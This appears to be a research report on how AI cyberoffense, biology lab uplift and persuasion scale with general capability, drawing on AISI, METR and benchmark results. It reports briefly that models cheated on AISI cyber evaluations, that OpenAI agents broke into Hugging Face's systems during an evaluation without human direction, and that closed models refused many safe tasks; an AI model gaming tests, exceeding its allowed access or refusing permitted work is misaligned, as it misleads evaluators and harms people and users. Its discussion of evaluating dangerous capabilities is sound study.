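Cyberoffense is the risk domain most likely to advance together with ordinary skills, because attacking software is largely programming. An attacker reads unfamiliar code, guesses where it might fail, runs it, studies the result and tries again, much as a programmer does when hunting for a bug. Both need persistence, since most attempts fail.

The skills needed for coding and cyberoffense overlap only partly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from *exploit development*, which means using a known flaw to make software do something unauthorised. Finding flaws is close to ordinary code review, but exploit development is further from everyday programming, because programmers want to remove bugs and don't need to control exactly what a program does when it fails. An attack on a company also involves moving through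 an unfamiliar network undetected, which coding tests don't measure.

### Time horizons for hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking skill much as METR measures software skill, by the length of the tasks a model can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses self-contained exercises in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

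Each attempt had a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI kept the limit low so that it could compare old and new models. Without this limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks over about the same period, also at 80% success.

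These two rates are very close. If both continued for two years, the software horizon would grow 1.5 times as much as the cyber horizon, a difference of less than three months of progress. With the November estimate of 8 months, the factor would have been 6.6. So the evidence for a close match was only a few months old and came from a few models. It didn't depend on any one of them, since leaving out a single model moved the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

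The token limit makes a bigger difference. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' cyber horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that equals about 13 months of progress. Newer models also gained more from the higher limit than older ones did, which made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. That increase would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to 2.9 months. Scores on software tests also rose with higher limits, so both curves might steepen, but they might no longer match.

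Horizons can double at the same rate and still differ in length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on METR's software tasks at 50% success. On METR's typical curve, the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, which would be about 24 minutes. AISI's figure of 16 minutes for hacking is 0.6 doublings shorter, a lag of about three months. This comparison is rough because the test conditions differ, but the lag is far shorter than the two years METR estimated for operating a computer.

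### The jump in April 2026

Two models then performed well above AISI's trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt and within the token limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI couldn't determine the task length at which these models start to fail.

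The software trend changed less. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortened the doubling time from 4.2 to 4.0 months. This suggests the model was further ahead of the trend in hacking than in software, although one extra model rarely changes a fitted trend much.

Epoch AI's hacking index, the Cyber ECI, shows a similar pattern. Its June 2026 version combined about fifteen benchmarks, two of them run by Lyptus Research, which also studies cyber time horizons. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some of that lead could come from a jump in general capability. Even so, a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have predicted this level of hacking skill several months too late.

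The size of the jump depends heavily on the test. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The Firefox and open-source results come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, the ExploitGym results from Cheng, Lucas and colleagues' *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), and the last row from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

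| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs fully hijacked | 1 | 10 |
| Known flaws exploited in ExploitGym, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| Average steps completed in a simulated network attack, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

The improvement is about ninetyfold in the first row and less than 40% in the last. One reason is that an exploit counts as a success only if every part works. Suppose an exploit has 20 steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the exploit about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time, about thirty times as often.

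A steady improvement in coding could therefore look like a sudden jump in hacking ability. A threshold based on complete attacks may give little warning, because a model could score near zero in one release and cross the threshold in the next. Tests that give credit for partial progress offer more warning. ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser component, divides each exploit into 16 stages. Cheng and colleagues report that models from Opus 4.6 onwards had begun to progress through the intermediate stages. Mythos Preview took full control in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so in the standard setup.

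### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an attack takes many connected steps. The model starts with access to one part of the network. In one range, The Last Ones, it has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines to take over a company's network. AISI estimates that this would take an expert 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

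*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these ranges. Performance rose with the amount of computation, without a plateau. The table adds later results for The Last Ones, including those of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. These later results come from AISI's posts and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

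| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest US models, by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI thinks much of the public argument over whether GPT-5.5 was just as good arose because both versions of Mythos Preview had the same name and some comparisons used the weaker one. Shared names also make it harder to date when a model crosses a threshold, since the crossing can happen between two versions that the public sees as one release.

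As of late November 2026, AISI had not published cyber scores for any model newer than Kimi K3, although OpenAI had judged in September that GPT-6 Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

### Was the skill trained or carried over?

Anthropic's researchers say they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. They called its hacking skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", Help Net Security reported. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announces a programme that gives the model to software companies so they can fix flaws in their software. It also attributes the skills to strong coding and reasoning, and reports that the model had the highest scores yet on a range of coding tests.

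If this is right, training on coding carries over strongly to exploit development, even though the two are different skills. A company would then find it very hard to make a model much better at programming without also making it better at hacking, even if it left security tasks out of the training.

But the denial covers only explicit training. Repairing bugs in browsers and operating systems is ordinary coding practice, and it teaches a model a great deal about how such software fails. Outsiders can't tell how many of Mythos Preview's training tasks involved such repairs. Coding and cyberoffense may be closely related skills, in which case carry-over between them is weak evidence that coding practice would also improve persuasion.

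GPT-5.5's results weakly support Anthropic's account. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it was the second model to finish The Last Ones and did slightly better than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level tasks. Two companies reached about the same level within weeks, as one would expect if hacking skill follows from the coding and reasoning skills that all AI companies pursue. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that if hacking skill is a by-product of gains in these general skills, further increases could follow quickly.

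The two companies might also have trained for it at the same time. OpenAI, at least, does some training of this kind. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI modified for security work and offered to vetted experts.

### Models that code well and hack badly

Matching trends are weak evidence that two skills are linked. A better test is whether models that are good at one are also good at the other. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares five recent models on software and hacking tests run under similar conditions. PortBench, which asks models to rewrite programs in another language, is private, so developers can't have trained on it. All the scores are percentages.

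| Model | PortBench (rewriting programs) | SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | CTF-Archive (security challenges) | ExploitBench (exploit development) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 80.1 | 89.6 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 70.5 | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7 | 87.1 | 48.4 | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7 | 75.3 | 39.3 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.8 | 73.6 | 32 (partly estimated) | – |

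Scores on the security challenges correlate at 0.97 with PortBench, 0.89 with the science test GPQA Diamond, and only 0.68 with SWE-bench Verified. With only five models, these differences mean little. The table is about as consistent with one general factor behind all the scores as with a specific link between coding and hacking.

GLM-5.2 scores within six points of GPT-5.5 on a public bug-fixing test, but only about half as high in exploit development. It also scores about half as high on PortBench, another coding test, so its coding is probably weaker than the public test suggested, and its hacking is in line with its coding. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be level with a US model from December 2025 overall and with one from February 2026 in hacking, which would make it slightly better at hacking than its overall level would suggest.

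DeepSeek's models show the same pattern. V4 looked roughly equal to the best US models on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, but CAISI found that it lagged behind them on both PortBench and the security challenges. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek V3.1 trailed the best US model most in software engineering and hacking.

Kimi K3 is a stronger candidate. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 465* that it typically matches or trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard tests, but also noticed some brittleness. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Kimi K3's developer. In the joint government test, Kimi K3 took full control in none of the 41 ExploitBench cases, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

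That comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts only complete exploits. With partial credit, Kimi K3 scored 32%, not very far below Opus 4.8's 38% in CAISI's earlier test. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain the weakness. A model trained this way might copy the skills that show up in everyday use and miss the rarer ones. But nobody has published Kimi K3's score on a private coding test, and it could turn out to resemble GLM-5.2.

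Models with similar coding ability can differ considerably in one part of hacking. The clearest example is two of the best models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. They are nearly equal on PortBench, and GPT-5.5 is ahead on the security challenges, but Mythos Preview leads by more than 16 points in exploit development. A company that used a coding score, or even a general hacking score, to estimate when models will become capable of the most dangerous part of hacking could be off by months.

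Results also differ by task for GLM-5.2. Two security firms found it on a par with leading US models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it about 4 months behind the best closed models on short tasks and almost 7 months behind on cyber ranges. On one range, The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan, which long coding projects also require.

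Low scores can also come from refusals. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks with their normal safeguards on. Five of the seven closed models refused every request that the researchers classed as risky and 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open models rarely refused and had the highest success rates. Someone comparing these scores with coding scores might conclude that the closed models were good at coding but bad at hacking. AISI and CAISI ran their capability tests with the companies' system-level safeguards switched off, which makes their comparisons more reliable.

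### Test networks and real targets

Coding and hacking might also look more alike in tests than they are in practice. AISI's short exercises and METR's software tasks both take place on a computer, have a definite goal and let the model check its own work. In both sets, the computation a model needs rises with the time a skilled person would take. AISI found no benefit from extra computation on a test of medical conversations, where every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. The two curves may therefore match partly because the tasks are of a similar type.

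AISI's ranges leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult. They have no defenders watching the network, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. The designers also built in a route to the goal. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI says it is building ranges with active defences. If success on those depends more on stealth and judgement than on coding, scores may follow coding ability less closely.

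Cheating may also have inflated the scores. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating is harder to define in hacking than in an exam, because an attacker can use any route that works. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had 157 successes, or 226 if we include those where it exploited a different flaw from the intended one.

Results on real software are mixed. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and one that had gone unnoticed in a security-focused operating system for 27 years. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch AI points out that spending on the search also rose sharply, with up to $100 million in free usage from Anthropic, and older models might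 have found many of the same flaws. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its advantage in finding flaws is therefore less certain than its advantage in exploiting them.

AI agents have also attacked at least one live target. Saebo and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, during a cybersecurity evaluation and without human direction. One incident isn't enough to estimate a success rate against defended networks, but it shows that these skills can work outside simulations.

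## Biology knowledge and laboratory work

A model can carry out a cyberattack entirely on a computer, but making a biological weapon requires physical work in a laboratory. A model could therefore know a lot about biology without making anyone much more dangerous. Models' biological knowledge has risen with their general capability, and they now outscore experts on most written tests. It is much less clear how far they help people in the laboratory.

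### Written tests of biology

The best-known test of practical knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover things that go wrong in virology laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialties scored 22.1%. In April 2026, SecureBio, the organisation that runs the test, gave it to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0%, becoming the second, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who had taken the test.

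The scoring rule makes the gap look bigger than it is. Suppose every question has five statements and the test-taker judges each one independently. A score of 22% then requires judging 74% of the statements correctly, and a score of 44% requires 85%. On these assumptions, o3 doubled the virologists' score by misjudging about 40% fewer statements.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with people who hold PhDs, using private sets of open-ended questions. The experts scored 38% in biology. Models first passed that score in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher than the experts' score. Models passed the experts at troubleshooting experiments in mid-2024 and at troubleshooting from photographs in mid-2025. The first and last of these dates are about a year and a half apart, even though all three skills amount to giving good advice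 about biology.

These scores probably follow the general factor, as hazardous biology knowledge did in Ren and colleagues' study. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and the top score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that we should expect this, since virology is a science like any other and models are reaching PhD level in the others. However, many of the older tests are now too easy to measure further progress. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models scored below experts on most multiple-choice biology tests in early 2023 but soon approached perfect scores, with the VCT an exception.

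### Biology tasks that need software

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can carry out biology tasks with programming tools and, for some tasks, web search. In separate tasks, the model designs short pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence, tries to get a sequence past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and programs a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. The human comparison group was biologists with a PhD or similar experience who could program, and they had up to five hours for each task.

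The table shows average scores, where 1 is perfect. Liu and colleagues left out attempts that a model refused.

| | DNA design | Getting past order checks | Programming a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused at least half) | Refused all | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (refused at least half) | Refused all | 1.00 |
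| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | Refused all | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

GPT-5.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.4 on all three tasks in SecureBio's April tests, but did not set a new high score on any of them. Models were weakest at getting past order checks, the only task with no published method to follow.

The experts probably did worse on ABC-Bench than they would in their own work. Every task required a solution in code, whereas a biologist designing DNA would normally use a dedicated program or do it by hand. Some of the experts lost points through programming errors. ABC-Bench therefore measures coding as well as biology, so its scores are likely to follow general capability closely. It also shows how better coding can improve a model's performance on biology tasks without extra training in biology.

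Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the robot's instructions in three separate experiments, and the DNA came out correctly each time. A person set up the robot, told the model where the materials were, and passed on any error messages.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much people can do at a computer with a model's help. A model's own score doesn't show this. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between access to AI models and access to only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks, usually one each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.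 The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy across eight sets of tasks. Access to models multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 4.16, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high, rather than 4.16 times as the paper describes it.

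On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, models raised the novices' score from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. In general molecular biology, experts scored higher than novices with models, 32.5% to 25.3%.

The novices using models often scored lower than the models alone. In molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from this exam online, which may have inflated their scores.

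On one long virology task, models didn't help. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. If so, much of the benefit on other tasks may come from help finding the right information. The result is not very reliable, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

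The overall effect is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but only ten people supplied the answers to six of the eight sets of tasks. AISI found a similar effect on a different written task, where non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable laboratory plan compared with people who had only the internet.

Earlier studies had found much less benefit. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of GPT-4 with 100 participants, which found at most a mild and statistically insignificant benefit, and an exercise by the research organisation RAND, which found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. The tasks differed, so one can't draw a trend line through these results. Still, models probably became more useful for this kind of work between those studies and the newer ones.

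### Novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety classifiers switched off.

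Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks, which together resembled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence but used harmless materials. Staff told them the goal of each task and trained them in safety, but didn't explain the methods or the equipment. Participants had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

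The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the group with models succeeded more often.

| Outcome | Success rate with models divided by rate without | 95% interval |
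|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |

The best evidence that models helped came from growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success rates was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so one significant result is only modest evidence.

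### How much uplift the trial could have missed

The main result leaves open whether models gave uplift. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the group with models had finished the core tasks, that group would have had the higher success rate.

The trial was large for a laboratory study, but too few people in either group succeeded for it to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A doubling would matter a great deal if it applied to real attempts to make a weapon.

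The trial is more informative about very large effects. If the 77 people would otherwise have succeeded at the internet group's rate, and models had multiplied their odds by 4.16, as in the computer-based study, about 17 would have finished the core tasks, but only four did. The internet group's rate is based on just five people who finished, and Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing estimates from such different studies. Even so, uplift in mid-2025 was probably smaller in the laboratory than on written tasks.

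Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis designed after the trial. They estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. When they divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but a clear result on the outcome chosen in advance would have been stronger evidence.

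METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by one of the people who ran the trial, reports that the result surprised most experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. In a survey before the results, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of novices would succeed with models and 12% without. They overestimated both groups' success rates and the effect of the models.

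Newer models might do better, but there is little evidence from laboratories yet. Chan and colleagues' September 2026 review of uplift studies cites no randomised laboratory trial with newer models. AISI reported in December 2025 that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates and no comparison with people who had only the internet. The heavier users may also have succeeded more often because they were more motivated. In Hong and colleagues' trial, heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

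Trials like this will usually be out of date when they appear. METR reports that this one took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Companies often release a model only days or a few weeks after finishing it, so they have to rely largely on other evidence to judge whether it has reached their biology thresholds. METR proposes running large trials about every six months to check what the written tests mean in practice.

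### Why laboratory help lags behind knowledge

The most common explanation is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill that is hard to put into words, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that people learn such skills better by watching.

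But this can't be the whole explanation, because growing cells depends heavily on such skills and more than half of the internet group managed it. Far fewer people managed to assemble DNA, which depends more on choosing the right materials and pieces of DNA. The models often gave wrong answers about both. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. Some of the apparent gap between knowledge and laboratory skill therefore came from gaps in the models' knowledge, or from people's difficulty in drawing on it. Claude Sonnet 4, which participants could use, scored 0.96 on ABC-Bench's DNA design task when it had programming tools. The two tasks aren't the same, but better tools might have prevented some of these errors.

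Novices are also poor at noticing when a model is wrong, and they may not know what to ask next. An experienced biologist can ask a precise question and reject a bad answer. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although in AISI's tests the best models were by then better than experts at troubleshooting from photographs. More images might not have helped, since participants who uploaded more were no more successful at growing cells.

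These mistakes take longer to correct when feedback is slow. A programmer usually sees an error message within seconds, and in the robot experiments, o4-mini-high consistently corrected an error after seeing the message once. Growing cells typically took three or four attempts, and half of the group with models succeeded within 31 days, compared with 45 days for half of the internet group. A failed experiment may not show which step went wrong, so a model has less information when it suggests a correction.

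Laboratory work probably also gives models less to learn from. People write down procedures more often than the small adjustments that make them work, and a computer can't check a physical experiment automatically. AI companies may not learn much about laboratory work from their users either. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports interviews with 12 laboratory and field scientists, who found AI most useful for tasks such as writing and data analysis. One, who studies brain activity in rodents, used it only at home or in an office next to the laboratory.

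Outside a trial, a person would also need a laboratory, equipment and materials, which a model can help them find but can't supply. Hong and colleagues provided all of these and used separate, simplified tasks, so a real project would be harder in those respects. It could be easier in others, because people could work together, consult outsiders and continue for more than eight weeks.

### How knowledge can rise while real harm stays out of reach

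A simple model shows why a strong correlation with general capability doesn't mean that the laboratory threshold is close. Suppose that a project succeeds only if the person has correct instructions and also manages to carry them out. The chance of success is

$$P = k(g)\,h$$

where $k$ is the chance that the instructions are correct, which rises with general capability $g$, and $h$ is the chance that the person can carry out correct instructions.

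Suppose a novice with correct instructions succeeds 10% of the time ($h = 0.1$), and a company sets its threshold at a 15% chance of success. If a weak AI model gives correct instructions 30% of the time, the novice succeeds 3% of the time. If a strong model does so 90% of the time, the novice succeeds 9% of the time. Across AI models, the chance of success is perfectly correlated with knowledge, because it is always one tenth of $k$. But even perfect instructions would raise it only to 10%, so the novice will never reach the threshold unless $h$ also rises. In the crossing-date model, this means that a risk can have the highest possible loading and still have no crossing date.

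In practice, $h$ depends partly on the model, because a good model can coach someone through practical problems as well as provide instructions. The results for growing cells hint at this. $h$ also varies greatly between people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the trial, argues that uplift for experts matters more than uplift for novices and will come first. If $h$ is 0.5 for a trained biologist, a model only has to give correct instructions 30% of the time to reach the 15% threshold.

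A trained biologist may already have good instructions, so a model may add less. Chan and colleagues expect experts to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while people with some university training may benefit more than complete novices. The trial found no sign that models helped participants with more biology experience more at growing cells, but all the participants were near-beginners. A threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds and one for helping experts could therefore be crossed at quite different times, even with the same models.

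Researchers also disagree about how large a barrier $h$ is. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis, published after the trial, which argues that others have overstated the importance of tacit knowledge. It found that current models could accurately guide someone through making a live virus from purchased DNA. This is strong evidence that $k$ is high, but it doesn't show that a novice could follow the guidance successfully. The unexpectedly high success rate in growing cells better supports the claim about tacit knowledge, because it comes from people who did the lab work.

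Automation could raise $h$ much faster than training people would. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system in which AI models direct a two-armed robot that grows cells about as well as a person does. Robots also turn part of laboratory work into programming, where models improve quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.51 on ABC-Bench's robot task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00. If robots took over most of the physical work, the laboratory threshold might begin to follow coding ability, and the time between the two crossings could shrink. People are still needed, though. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the robot only moved and heated liquids, and somebody had to prepare the materials.

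## Persuasion

A model can persuade someone through text alone, without a laboratory. More capable models tend to be more persuasive, but among the leading ones, training methods and instructions seem to matter at least as much as size. General capability is therefore a poor guide to when models will reach a persuasion threshold, and it isn't obvious where to set one.

### How researchers measure persuasion

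In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, read a message from a model or chat with it, and then rate the statement again. Researchers randomly assign other participants to a control group that sees no persuasive material, because ratings can change without any attempt at persuasion. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If people who talked to a model average 58 and the control group averages 48, the effect is 10 points.

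An average effect does not show how the change is spread across people. An average of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

### Model size and single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. According to its preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), they had 24 models write 720 short messages on 10 American political issues and recruited 25,982 people. They gave all the open models the same training after pretraining, so that differences between them would mostly reflect size.

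A message from a model of average size (about 38 billion parameters) moved opinion by 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points, so going from 70 to 700 billion parameters would add only as much as going from 7 to 70 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading models in the test, were not significantly more persuasive than an open model with 7 billion parameters.

Diminishing returns to size are common in language models, so this curve doesn't show that persuasion departs from general capability. The reason the larger models did better is more informative. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for this score, the benefit of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The leading models already had perfect scores, which suggests that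 even larger models would be little more persuasive. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, though, and with 24 models it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of a score that rises with it.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

Models are more persuasive in a conversation, where people can argue back, than in a written message. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average. A written message from GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it by 10.5.

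The table shows how much each factor added to the effect of a conversation. "Finished models" are those that companies such as OpenAI had already trained for release.

| Factor | Comparison | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Scale | Ten times the training compute, open models with identical later training | 1.83 |
| Scale | Ten times the training compute, finished models | 0.32 (interval −1.18 to 1.85) |
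| Persuasion training | Picking the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.32 |
| Persuasion training | Picking the most persuasive reply, finished models | 0.63 |
| Persuasion training | Imitating successful conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Developer's own update | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Prompting | "Use facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
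| Personalization | Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |

The persuasion training that worked used a second model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

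Several techniques that campaigners regard highly did badly. Models that tried to recast an issue in terms of the participant's moral values were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Personalization, which has worried many people since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, never added more than one point.

When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive setting of each factor, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, the estimate was 26.1 points.

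### Targeted training or general capability?

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* summarises the conversation study as showing that post-training, the training that follows pretraining, matters more than scale. That is a fair summary of the largest numbers, but it groups together two kinds of training that have different implications for when models cross risk thresholds.

Training aimed at persuasion clearly beat a tenfold increase in compute only in the open models. In the finished models it added 0.63 points, less than the 1.59 the overall trend predicts for ten times the compute. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that finished models write more uniform replies, which gives the system less variety to choose from. A company with full access to its own model could probably gain more than 0.63 points.

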